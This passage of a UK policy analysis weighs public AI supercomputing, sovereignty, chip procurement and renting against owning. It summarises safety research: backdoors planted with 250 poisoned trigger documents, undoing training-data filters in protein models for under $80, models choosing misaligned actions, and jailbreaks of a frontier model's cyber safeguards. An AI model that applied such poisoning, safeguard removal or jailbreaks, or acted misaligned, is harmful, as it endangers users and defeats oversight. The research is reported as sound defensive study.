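Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, lowering the figure from 45 to 9 per cent. A similar fall on the held-back questions suggests that the model had not just memorised answers. Bad examples added six points on the matching questions and nothing on the others.

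Most of the benefit remained after post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples throughout also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggested that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. But bad examples introduced late in training had a lasting effect.

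The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026), a collection of ten projects from the machine's first year, summarises the finding as bad role models producing bad behaviour and good role models producing good behaviour. The claim about good role models is well supported, but the claim about bad ones is too simple.

The method is easy to adopt. A developer could add the good examples only at the end of training, where they made up about 0.1 per cent of all the text, and still get most of the benefit. The method lowered average scores across seven standard tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

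Tice and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Their tests asked models to choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world, but models of this size are too weak for realistic tests in which an AI uses tools over many steps. The researchers could not afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results vary by chance. Their post-training was also simpler than that of the big companies, and left out the reinforcement learning that is now common there. The method also failed to stop a model that has learned a narrow bad habit from behaving badly more generally.

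A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45 per cent baseline may reflect the lack of any consistent preference more than a bad character. The experiment shows convincingly that a little text can give a small model a strong preference for the approved answer, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary web text makes models dangerous.

Each full training run took about 20,000 H100-hours. Isambard-AI could supply that in under four hours if it did nothing else, at a cost to the public of at least £25,000. An academic with four GPUs, the typical allowance in the American surveys, would need 208 days for one run, and the experiment needed several. The experiment is a clear example of safety research that a national machine can easily support but a normal university budget cannot.

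We cannot attribute all of this work to Isambard, though. Tice and colleagues thanked the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access to Isambard, but they also thanked Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference for compute, and did not say which runs took place where. For the ordinary-text version, they reused a partly trained model from an earlier project, which appears to have been trained on a commercial cluster.

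### Poisoned documents

The Bristol collection's other AI security story is about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents on the web in the hope that a company will train a model on them. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when somebody types a particular phrase. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the attack harder as models and their training sets grow.

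Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a model stays nearly constant as models get larger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionately more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

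Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. They reproduced the pattern with a more worrying backdoor, where a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, but they planted it during fine-tuning. Even so, the main result overturned the comforting assumption that such attacks are difficult, since an attacker can easily write 250 web pages.

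This was a joint project of AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. University of Bristol staff correctly describe it as a study that used Isambard-AI, but the researchers acknowledge the machine without saying what they ran on it. They used Baskerville, the Birmingham system, for follow-up experiments. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, carried out the 72 main training runs with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, and the researchers do not say whose hardware he used. It would therefore be wrong to credit the main finding to Isambard-AI.

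### Filtered proteins

Another study is easier to attribute and better fits the argument from interests. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) examined a safeguard for AI models that work with proteins. These models learn from proteins' amino acid sequences, much as a language model learns from text. Biologists use them to design drugs, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' parameters, so they cannot control what users do next. The developers of two prominent models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, therefore left many viral sequences out of the training data, hoping to make the models poor at virology.

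Seven of the twelve researchers worked at AISI. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins worked at first, making the models worse at predicting viral proteins while hardly affecting their performance on other proteins, and it had more effect on larger models. But much of the damage was to predictions for one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. In a test of how well the largest model predicted the effects of mutations, filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza.

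The researchers then trained the filtered models a little further on the missing sequences, as an attacker might, and the models regained the lost ability. For the largest model this took between 12 and 20 H100-hours, which would cost less than $80 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. Training that model originally would have taken roughly 4,700 H100-hours at the same efficiency, so removing the safeguard took less than half of one per cent of the computing needed to build the model. The cost of removal rose with the size of the model, so filtering might still help protect much larger ones. The researchers concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard on its own, and that governments or developers may have to control access to the models or to the dangerous data.

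As is common in expensive experiments, the team trained each model only once, used a single design, and stopped well short of the original models' training length. They measured skill at predicting viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm. They also left out the cost of finding the sequences, although most of these are public.

Maiwald and colleagues acknowledged only one computer, Isambard-AI. Outsiders are also well placed to produce a result like theirs, since a developer that relies on filtering has little to gain from showing that it can be undone for $80.

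Earlier research on ordinary language models produced similar evidence. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested filters that removed text about dangerous subjects from the training data. Filtering resisted tampering much better than safeguards added after training, but Maiwald and colleagues calculated that someone who already had suitable data could reverse it for under $100. The *Deep Ignorance* team credited "the Isambard compute cluster" only for the tampering experiments, in which they tried to undo their own safeguard. They thanked the cloud company CoreWeave for the GPUs on which they developed the filters, and the commercial provider Prime Intellect for support during pretraining.

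Smaller projects also use the machine. *MoRFI* (2026), for instance, acknowledges Isambard-AI. It studies how to identify meaningful patterns in the internal activity of language models, using three existing open models. Such acknowledgements are most of the public evidence for now, but they are a poor measure of a programme because they don't record how much computing time anyone used.

### Cloud credits as another route

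On chips rented at $4 an hour each, the three largest protein models would have cost about $56,000 to train, and three full runs of the Alignment Pretraining experiment would have cost about $240,000. Most academics cannot afford these sums, but a research funder easily could, so a government that wanted more studies like these could simply pay for cloud time.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund, launched in 2025, that gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Grantees can also receive cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. Amazon Web Services, one of the backers, offered £5 million of cloud credits. At $4 an hour and $1.30 to the pound, that would buy about 1.6 million H100-hours, or 3 per cent of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Each of 60 projects would get about 27,000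 hours if the credits were shared equally, enough for one training run like those in *Alignment Pretraining* and a fair amount of testing.

Credits are practical because nobody has to build anything and researchers abroad can use them as easily as those in Britain. Credits for companies' models also pay for experiments on closed systems, which public machines cannot run without the companies' agreement. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which acknowledges money from the Alignment Project, belongs to the same line of research as Geodesic's work, so the two routes can evidently support similar science.

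But the project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as Amazon. For anyone who accepts the argument from interests, this is an awkward way to pay for independent scrutiny of AI companies, because even if the funders never interfere, they can decline to contribute again. Applications to the project are closed, and the AI Security Institute says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, whereas the Bristol grant pays for five years of operation. The state could avoid relying on company contributions by buying cloud time with its own money, at the commercial price.

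### How much of the machine goes to safety?

Safety came first in the grant terms, but it probably accounts for a small share of the machine's use. The University of Bristol counts around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in the first year. Two of its ten showcased projects are about AI security, but showcased projects are chosen for variety, so that proportion is a poor guide to shares of machine time. The few published figures suggest that safety's share is much lower. Even if all three full training runs for Alignment Pretraining took place in Bristol, they would use 60,000 GPU-hours, about 0.13 per cent of the machine's annual maximum. A project to build language models for Welsh and other British languages has used more than 500,000 GPU-hours, and a company working on dementia received a million.

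These figures exclude AISI's own use, which could make safety's share much larger. If AISI's use is modest, there is still a good case for guaranteeing safety researchers access. Their work needs little of the machine's capacity, other users justify most of the cost, and a finding about poisoned data or a failed safeguard may be worth far more than the computing time it took. But a small share of use can't justify much of the £225 million, let alone a twentyfold expansion. Defending the expansion on safety grounds requires showing that researchers have good experiments waiting that the present machines cannot run.

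### Are public machines too small?

Larger models are the obvious candidates for such experiments. According to the UK Government, several countries are building AI campuses that will each draw more than a gigawatt. Isambard-AI's site has five megawatts, so nobody will train a rival to the leading commercial models there. If the dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable systems, studying small ones could miss it. Tice and colleagues acknowledged that their models were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest in commercial use, and left open whether their method would work at that scale.

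How much this matters depends on whether the effect changes with model size. In the poisoning study it hardly changed over a twentyfold range, which is some reason to expect it in larger models. A later Geodesic paper, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It addressed the spread of narrow bad habits, a problem Alignment Pretraining had failed to solve. The researchers invented a new token and trained a model on documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in a special "quarantine" marked by that token. They then taught the model to give reckless medical, financial and sporting advice with the token present, and tested whether the bad behaviour continued when the token was removed.

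The special documents partly worked for an open model of 120 billion parameters. The model gave risky advice in 21 per cent of cases, against 49 per cent for a comparison model without the documents, and on broader tests of misalignment the rate fell from 41 to 17 per cent. But the results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. A much simpler technique, which tells the model during the bad training that it is supposed to give harmful advice, worked at least as well.

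O'Brien and colleagues, who had access to Isambard through AISI, show that outside researchers can now work with models far larger than 6.9 billion parameters, provided somebody else has paid for the pretraining. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, 20 of Bristol's chips have enough memory to retrain a 120-billion-parameter model, and 92 chips, under 2 per cent of the machine, have enough for a 550-billion-parameter model. The supply of good open models limits this kind of research more than the number of chips does.

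Outsiders have to rely on the companies only for pretraining at the largest scales. In the poisoning study, for example, researchers at AISI and the Turing Institute ran the early experiments that led to the central hypothesis, and a researcher affiliated with Anthropic then led the large training runs that tested it. Anthropic was willing to help publish an unwelcome fact about how its own products are made, but another company, or Anthropic under more commercial pressure, might not be.

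## The case for national control and economic growth

Anyone who depends on an American AI company also depends on the US government, which regulates it. British ministers have cited this dependence, along with economic growth, as a reason for buying computers.

In its Compute Roadmap of July 2025, the UK Government argued that a country with its own machines can protect sensitive data, give national priorities first access to computing time, and keep working when a crisis abroad interrupts supplies. As hospitals, banks and public services come to rely on AI, an interruption will do more harm. In the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, published on 8 June 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, added that Britain could remain dependent on technology that others develop and control, or build strengths that would give it influence over its suppliers.

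Ministers also expect domestic computing capacity to attract AI companies and keep them in Britain. The Roadmap casts some doubt on this, since it acknowledges that training generally depends less on location than other AI work. A company in London can train a model in Norway about as easily as in Bristol. Young companies are presumably attracted to the AIRR because it is free. That may well keep them in the country, but cloud credits might do the same.

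### Four meanings of sovereignty

Ministers say their aim is sovereignty, but they define it loosely. The Roadmap's aim is capacity that is in the UK and serves national goals, not self-sufficiency. Hazell (2026) reports in *UK Sovereign AI* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described sovereignty as having enough leverage to make one's own choices. Almost any purchase could meet one of these definitions. It is more useful to distinguish four kinds of sovereignty, because each protects against something different.

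| Meaning | What it mainly offers | Does Isambard-AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on British soil | Data stays in the country, and British authorities can reach the hardware | Yes |
| British ownership | Profits and decisions about investment stay in Britain | Yes, in the sense that public money paid for it and a British university runs it |
| British-designed chips | Business for British firms, and something to bargain with | No, apart from some Arm technology |
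| Legal control over access | Nobody abroad can cut off the users | Yes for the present machine, but not for its replacement |

NVIDIA designed the superchips installed in Bristol, although their CPUs use processor technology from Arm, which has its headquarters in Cambridge. Arm fits some of these meanings but not others, since its designs are British but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of the company. Hardly any country could pass the chip test at every stage of the supply chain. Olson (2026) pointed out in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that NVIDIA relies on a Taiwanese manufacturer, which in turn relies on Dutch equipment.

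Relying on American chips leaves Britain exposed to US restrictions, but the harm would be gradual. The US government could refuse to license the export of the next machine, or restrict spare parts and software updates. The 5,448 superchips already in Bristol would keep running, and British officials would still decide who used them. A company that rents access to an American model, by contrast, can lose it within hours.

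An American-owned data centre in Britain offers less protection than its location suggests, because American law can require an American company to hand over data or cut off customers wherever its servers are. This matters for the AIRR because part of its expansion will come from commercial clouds. The UK government earmarked up to £250 million for cloud capacity, according to its progress report *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, from the newsletter Information Matters, reports that DSIT then looked for a single broker to combine existing clouds, most of them American. That capacity could be in Britain but still be American-owned and subject to American law.

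### Sovereign AI

Sovereign AI is the government's attempt to build up British-owned companies. It has a budget of up to £500 million, which it manages with the state-owned British Business Bank, and it launched its investment fund in April 2026. Like a venture capital firm, it buys shares in young companies, but it can also offer them things that private investors can't. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists free time on the AIRR, funding for datasets and automated laboratories, and refunds of visa costs for foreign recruits. Sovereign AI also offers small companies government contracts, worth up to £180 million in total, to solve problems in areas such as the NHS and defence, and lets them keep the intellectual property.

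To get machine time, a company must do AI research and development in the UK. Officials then consider its importance to British capability, its growth prospects, the quality of its research and whether it needs a lot of compute. Some companies receive time without selling the state any shares. One company working on dementia received a million GPU-hours. That much time costs the public at least £1.26 million, and would cost about £3 million on chips rented at $4 an hour. For a start-up, this support is comparable to an early funding round. In June 2026 ministers said they would double the compute available to companies in the fund's portfolio.

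The unit's first projects, in 2025, went beyond investing in companies and included £8 million for OpenBind, a consortium building an open dataset of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, named Cursive and Ineffable Intelligence among the fund's early investments. Cosine, another company in the programme, is training a coding model for British banks and defence firms.

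The economic case for subsidising research is weak when companies keep their results to themselves. Sovereign AI offers a different justification, that the companies and their skills will stay in Britain. But successful start-ups attract foreign buyers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory stayed in London under American ownership. Ministers can block some takeovers of AI companies under a 2021 national security law, whether or not the state holds shares. Whether the fund keeps control in Britain may therefore depend as much on ministers' willingness to block a lucrative sale as on how well it chooses companies.

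### A promise to buy chips

The Hardware Plan is mainly about British-designed chips. Its most unusual measure is a £150 million advance market commitment, which ministers raised from £100 million. The UK government's press release for the plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, describes this as a binding promise to buy a product that nobody has yet developed commercially, provided it meets a specification agreed beforehand. The product is a new kind of inference chip that must outperform the best hardware now available.

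The promise is meant to break a deadlock. A company has to spend years and millions of pounds on a chip before it knows whether the design works. Customers don't want to order an unproven chip, and investors don't want to pay for one that has no customers.

A government guarantee to buy a chip could make it worth developing. In an invented example, a chip costs £60 million to develop and has an even chance of working. If it works, the company expects to earn £100 million from ordinary customers after manufacturing costs. The expected return is half of that, £50 million, so the company doesn't go ahead. If the government guarantees an order that would add £40 million to those earnings, the expected return rises to £70 million and the project becomes worthwhile. If the chip fails, the government pays nothing, whereas it would have lost the money if it had given a grant.

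Donors made a similar promise in 2009 to bring pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Chips are a harder case, because the disease did not change much while the vaccine makers worked, but NVIDIA keeps releasing faster chips. A specification that is demanding when officials write it may be ordinary by the time a start-up delivers its chip. If officials ask for much more to allow for this, perhaps no start-up will qualify.

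The £150 million order is also small for the industry. Fractile, one of the British firms that ministers hope will compete, raised £165 million in a single round in May 2026. Several suppliers might share the order, and it can't create a market by itself. It could still give a start-up its first large installation, with real users whose results would help persuade bigger customers. Ministers planned to award the money in summer 2026 and then provide £250 million for other specialised chips. Both sums fall within the £750 million budget for a mixed-chip supercomputer due in 2030.

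Foreign companies may be able to win some of this money, since the press release describes British firms only as "well placed to compete". The aim of buying the best machine for researchers conflicts with the aim of supporting British designers. A British winner would probably have to manufacture abroad, so the purchase would give Britain more bargaining power but would not secure its supply of chips.

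According to the press release, 5 per cent of a trillion-dollar AI chip market would bring Britain $50 billion (roughly £38 billion) in revenue. It puts the revenue of the entire British semiconductor sector at £10.6 billion in 2024/25, rising to about £17 billion in 2030 if growth is high. The 5 per cent is an aspiration and not a sound basis for estimating what the plan will return.

### AI Growth Zones

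Public machines will supply only a small share of Britain's computing, and the government expects private companies to build the rest. It plans to help them mainly through AI Growth Zones, which its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* defined as areas with better access to power and support for planning approvals. The first was to be at Culham in Oxfordshire. Ministers want each major site to have at least 500 megawatts available by 2030, a hundred times the power available to Isambard-AI, and they forecast that the country will need at least six gigawatts in all.

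By January 2026 the government had designated five zones, two of them in Wales and one in Scotland. It credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. That is nearly £1.9 million of investment per job, so the growth case can't rest much on employment at the sites. The government acknowledged that it still had to move the zones "from designation to delivery". In June it described £28 billion of private investment as confirmed, but that investment still had to be turned into working data centres.

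The zones put computers in Britain and should make it easier for British companies to rent computing power nearby. They don't guarantee British ownership, and a foreign operator would still be subject to its own government's orders.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Such an order came on 12 June 2026, four days after ministers published the Hardware Plan. A US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Its older models stayed available.

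The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company replied that a demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The British government asked for an exemption from the ban. One source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Two weeks after the ban, the US Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

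British users could switch to older or rival models in the meantime, so the immediate harm to most of them was probably modest. The harm to security teams was more serious. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban covered cyber defenders from allied countries. The precedent matters too. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) warned that if such blocks became frequent, British companies that build on American models would always be a step behind. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

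The episode casts doubt on the idea that expertise gives Britain influence. *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal* (Holly, 2026) points out that AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release and made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". Sovereign AI had also formed a partnership with Anthropic in 2025, which ministers said would give Britain a "stake" in frontier AI. Neither the testing nor the partnership secured an exemption, though American officials reportedly wanted the models withdrawn from everybody, so an ally had little to bargain over. But in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered AISI its next model, Mythos 5.1, and *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) concluded that the institute's access had always depended on American goodwill.

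### What a British supercomputer could have done

Hazell described the shutdown as "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". It was a case for having an alternative, but more British chips would not have restored Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps the model's parameters private and the American government had forbidden the company to serve foreigners. The models also disappeared from Amazon's cloud, so even customers using a data centre in London lost access.

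Isambard-AI could have run an open-weight model as a substitute. A developer can't take back such a model once somebody has downloaded it, and the best ones are only months behind closed models on cyber tasks. Doubleword, a British start-up, already uses the machine for inference. By a rough calculation, serving 100,000 programmers would take about 3,500 chips, if each programmer needed a million tokens in an eight-hour day and each chip generated 1,000 tokens a second across many users. That is nearly two-thirds of the machine, so most of the research on it would have to stop.

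That would be a useful emergency service for hospitals, utilities and security teams, but much too small for the whole economy. Most companies could manage without it by running an open model on their own servers or on rented chips. The public machine would matter most if rented chips became scarce or if an order also stopped American cloud companies from serving British customers. An emergency service would also need a tested model and an agreed list of priority users in advance, which would cost very little compared with another supercomputer.

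### Too small, or good enough?

The Startup Coalition's *Trump's Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* called the £500 million fund and the Hardware Plan the right answers, but "of completely the wrong magnitude". The group lobbies for young technology companies, which would benefit from a larger programme. It also blamed high energy prices and outdated regulation, which more public machines would not fix. Holly imagined the United States rationing the tokens it supplied to other countries. That possibility is the best argument for building on a much larger scale, because a country that wanted to replace rationed American services would need enough capacity to meet its whole demand. Isambard-AI could meet only a small fraction of it. Olson reported that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips through a single agreement, 40 times as many as Isambard-AI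 has in Bristol.

Kendall had already rejected that sort of contest, saying of data centres in January 2026 that "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. The alternative is to aim for models that are good enough for particular jobs. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, told Olson that this was possible on a machine of Isambard-AI's size. For example, a bank that wants summaries of its internal reports doesn't need a model that can solve advanced mathematics.

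Cosine's model, Lumen Sovereign, will be the first real test. BT, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems are among the institutions helping to shape it. In June Hazell expected delivery in late 2026, but by December the company was planning to offer the model early in 2027. A bank could run it on its own servers, keep its data in-house and fall back on it if an American supplier withdrew. The public machine therefore has to handle only the training, while customers supply the chips for everyday use. This makes the aim feasible and requires far less public capacity than a national replacement for American AI would.

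Cosine also has to compete with Chinese models that anyone can download for free. Olson responded that British banks can influence what a domestic model learns. But they could get some of that influence by fine-tuning a foreign model, so the argument is stronger for weapons manufacturers and other buyers that can't accept a Chinese model at all. A model good enough to summarise reports may not be good enough for cyber defence, where the attacker may be using the best model available, so the security teams that lost access to Mythos 5 in June would still have reason to want it back.

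## The case for spending less, renting or sharing

In June 2026 the government announced funding for two AI laboratories whose leaders hope to reduce the need for huge computers. University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, which will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which will look for ways to train AI without vast central machines. Jakob Foerster, the head of BOLD, said in the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable* that Britain would not get ahead in AI by outspending the biggest technology companies. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* presented the decision as a recognition that Britain can't compete with those companies by putting large amounts of money and computing power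 into AI.

Supporting the labs still means providing compute, though. They share up to £60 million over six years and also get computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. Foerster objects to relying on scale alone, but his researchers will still need chips to test their methods.

He is right about the scale. The government's 2030 target of 420 AI exaFLOPS equals about 106,000 of Isambard-AI's chips, less than half of the 220,000 that Anthropic gained through a single agreement. There is also good evidence that better methods can replace hardware. DSIT cites a finding by OpenAI that by 2019 a standard image-recognition result took 44 times less computing than in 2012, and the later rival to RETFound, the eye-scan model, needed 400 times less than RETFound did. Efficiency research is worth paying for because it reduces the computing that everybody needs for a given ability. But large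 companies can apply the same published methods on their own machines, so it won't close the gap with them.

### Researchers, data and adoption

The £300 million that Isambard-AI costs over five years could instead pay for about 1,500 doctoral students, judging by the labs' budgets. According to UKRI, each lab has £2 million set aside for at least ten students, or up to £200,000 per student. The £300 million could also pay for 37 datasets on the scale of OpenBind, the £8 million project on drug-like molecules.

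Funding for people and data is also easier to stop than funding for a supercomputer, where the state spends three-quarters of the money before anyone uses the machine. UKRI is giving each lab around £8 million at first, and planned to assess the labs in autumn 2026 before confirming the rest.

But students and machines are not straightforward substitutes. Isambard-AI had more than 4,000 users in its first year, so it cost less than £15,000 per user. A doctoral student costs £200,000 over four years, or £50,000 a year. An extra £15,000 may be well spent if the student's project needs a lot of machine time, but a shared university server is enough for a project that needs four GPUs. A few projects also use far more time than the rest, so the cost per user varies widely around the average.

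The money could also go to adoption, which means helping organisations use AI that already exists. UKTN's *The UK’s AI future depends on more than compute* (2026), an opinion article, describes a "growing disconnect" between national ambitions and the way organisations deploy AI. DSIT's own figures give this some support, as only 21 per cent of British businesses were using AI in July 2025, up from 13 per cent a year earlier. DSIT opens its case for compute with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add up to 1.5 per cent to annual productivity growth, but that estimate assumes widespread adoption. The 5,448 chips in Bristol do not directly help firms that don't know how to use existing AI tools.

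Nobody in this debate has shown whether a pound would bring more benefit if spent on GPUs, on training managers or on doctoral students. Ministers have found computing money easy to redirect at least once, when they cancelled an earlier set of projects in 2024.

### Do the chips go out of date?

A sceptic can also object that the hardware the state buys loses its value quickly. DSIT says that the performance of AI chips doubles roughly every 2.2 years, but it also gives an annual improvement of 31 per cent, which is slower. At the end of Isambard-AI's planned five years, a new chip would be nearly five times as fast as the ones in Bristol at the first rate, and about four times as fast at the second. A government that wanted to keep its computers close to the fastest available would have to buy new ones every few years.

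Rental prices suggest that old chips keep more of their value than this implies. The H100, the type on which Isambard-AI is based, came out in September 2022. Four years later it rented for $3.28 an hour, about 70 per cent of the price of its successor, the H200, and half that of the newer B200, according to a South Korean report (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). The price had risen 22 per cent in a month because companies that couldn't get the newest chips were renting old ones. The investor Michael Burry had argued a year earlier that technology companies were inflating their profits by overestimating how long their chips would last.

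Ornn, the company that supplied those prices, has since argued against Burry's position. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that a new NVIDIA generation doesn't necessarily make the last one obsolete, because people can run open-weight models cheaply on older hardware. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has some interest in an active market for old chips, but its reasoning fits the work done on public machines. A doctoral student fine-tuning an open model doesn't need this year's GPU. Isambard-AI will fall well behind the leading companies' machines by 2030 but will probably still be useful.

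### What it costs to own and to rent

Whether the state should own such a machine depends partly on the price of the alternative. Isambard-AI costs about £225 million to build and £15 million a year to run, or £300 million over five years. A sixth year would bring the total to £315 million if running costs stay the same and nothing major breaks. If the machine never stopped, its 5,448 chips would supply 238.6 million GPU-hours in five years or 286.3 million in six. In practice some of those hours are wasted, so the cost must be spread over the rest. The rates of use below are assumptions.

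| Share of hours used | Cost per used GPU-hour, five years | Cost per used GPU-hour, six years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1.26 | £1.10 |
| 90% | £1.40 | £1.22 |
| 80% | £1.57 | £1.38 |
| 70% | £1.80 | £1.57 |
| 60% | £2.10 | £1.83 |
| 50% | £2.51 | £2.20 |

Rental prices vary a good deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers of "neoclouds", newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, were paying $2.74 (£2.11 at $1.30 to the pound) per H100-hour, while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53 (£2.72). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a company blog updated in October 2026, lists $5.97 (£4.59) for blocks of H100s that Amazon's customers book and pay for in advance.

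At the neocloud price, the lowest rental price, owning the machine for five years is cheaper than renting if researchers use at least 60 per cent of its hours. That threshold falls to 46 per cent at the median advertised price and 27 per cent at Amazon's price. If researchers use 80 per cent of the hours, which is plausible for a popular machine, the state gets 191 million GPU-hours for its £300 million. Renting the same hours at the neocloud price would cost £402 million, so owning saves about a quarter.

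This result depends heavily on the date of the calculation. H100 rents rose by nearly 60 per cent in the year to November 2026, and an analyst suggested that this might reflect tight credit, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language report. Without a rise of that size, the neocloud price would be about $1.71, or £1.32. Owning would then be cheaper only if researchers used 95 per cent of the hours, and no shared machine is likely to be used that much. Rents may already be falling again, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks.

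A government that wanted thousands of chips for years would sign a long-term contract rather than pay by the hour. In 2024 the cloud company Lambda offered H100s for $1.89 an hour each on three-year terms, in clusters of 64 to 32,000, according to its *Train & fine-tune models on a GPU cloud built for AI workloads*. The customer would also pay for idle hours, so the rate of use no longer affects the comparison. Renting 5,448 chips at that price for five years would cost £347 million, about £47 million more than owning Isambard-AI. Owning therefore saves much less than the hourly prices suggest, and this estimate uses an old list price that a large customer could presumably have bargained down.

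The comparison leaves out some advantages of renting. The state pays most of the cost of its own machine in advance, while rent is spread over the years. Discounting both by 3.5 per cent a year, the Treasury's usual rate, raises the cost of owning by about 7 per cent relative to renting. A renter can also move to newer chips when the contract ends. The comparison also leaves out some advantages of owning. The Bristol figure already includes a support team, security, storage and a network that can join all the chips in a single job, while the cheapest rented chips may come with little of this. Cloud companies may charge extra for storing data or moving it out. The building and power supply at Bristol will also outlast the chips and could be used for their replacements.

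At late-2026 prices, owning a machine that stays busy is probably somewhat cheaper than renting, but not by enough to settle the argument on cost alone. The state cannot recover much of the £225 million spent on the existing machine, so it now pays only about 31p for each available GPU-hour, far below any rental price. Sceptics therefore have a much better case against buying another machine than for closing this one.

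The state could save a little more by renting abroad. DSIT acknowledges that people who train models can generally tolerate the delay of using an overseas data centre, and that British power cost about four times as much as American power in 2023. But electricity is only part of the bill. Most of Isambard-AI's running costs of £15 million a year are for power, so cutting the price by three-quarters would save between about £6 million and £11 million, or 10 to 19 per cent of what the machine costs in a year. DSIT's international comparison shows a similarly small saving, with training and running a large model costing £9.50 per watt of capacity in London, £8.40 in northern Virginia and £8.50 in Norway.

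### Security, guaranteed access and expertise

A government can provide public compute without owning the machines. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines public compute broadly enough to cover any scheme that uses government funds to serve particular groups. That would include vouchers for renting chips. Defenders of state ownership give reasons beyond price, and they emphasise security most.

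DSIT argues that healthcare, energy, defence and public services need to keep sensitive data under full national control. Congenica, for instance, did all its genetic analysis for the NHS inside Britain. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues designed Isambard-AI to resist state-sponsored hackers and corporate spies, with strict limits on what each user and administrator can do. A well-run commercial data centre in Britain can offer similar sensible precautions, and DSIT's definition of "sovereign compute" includes capacity that the government rents in British data centres. The government also already trusts foreign companies with a great deal of work, and UKTN puts its contracts with large American technology firms at an estimated £8 billion. The security argument has little force for most AI research, which uses public data. It is stronger for defence work and medical records, where a foreign court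 order for the data would be a serious problem.

Guaranteed access is a better argument for ownership. In spring 2026 rented clusters were so scarce that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared looking for one to buying drugs. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI laboratories find chips, so it knows the market well but also benefits when customers think chips are hard to find. Researchers who depended on hourly rentals would have faced higher prices and perhaps no chips at all, while Bristol's users would have been unaffected. A long rental contract gives most of the same protection, provided the supplier honours it. The shortage is therefore a reason for the state to secure computing power for several years, whether by renting or buying.

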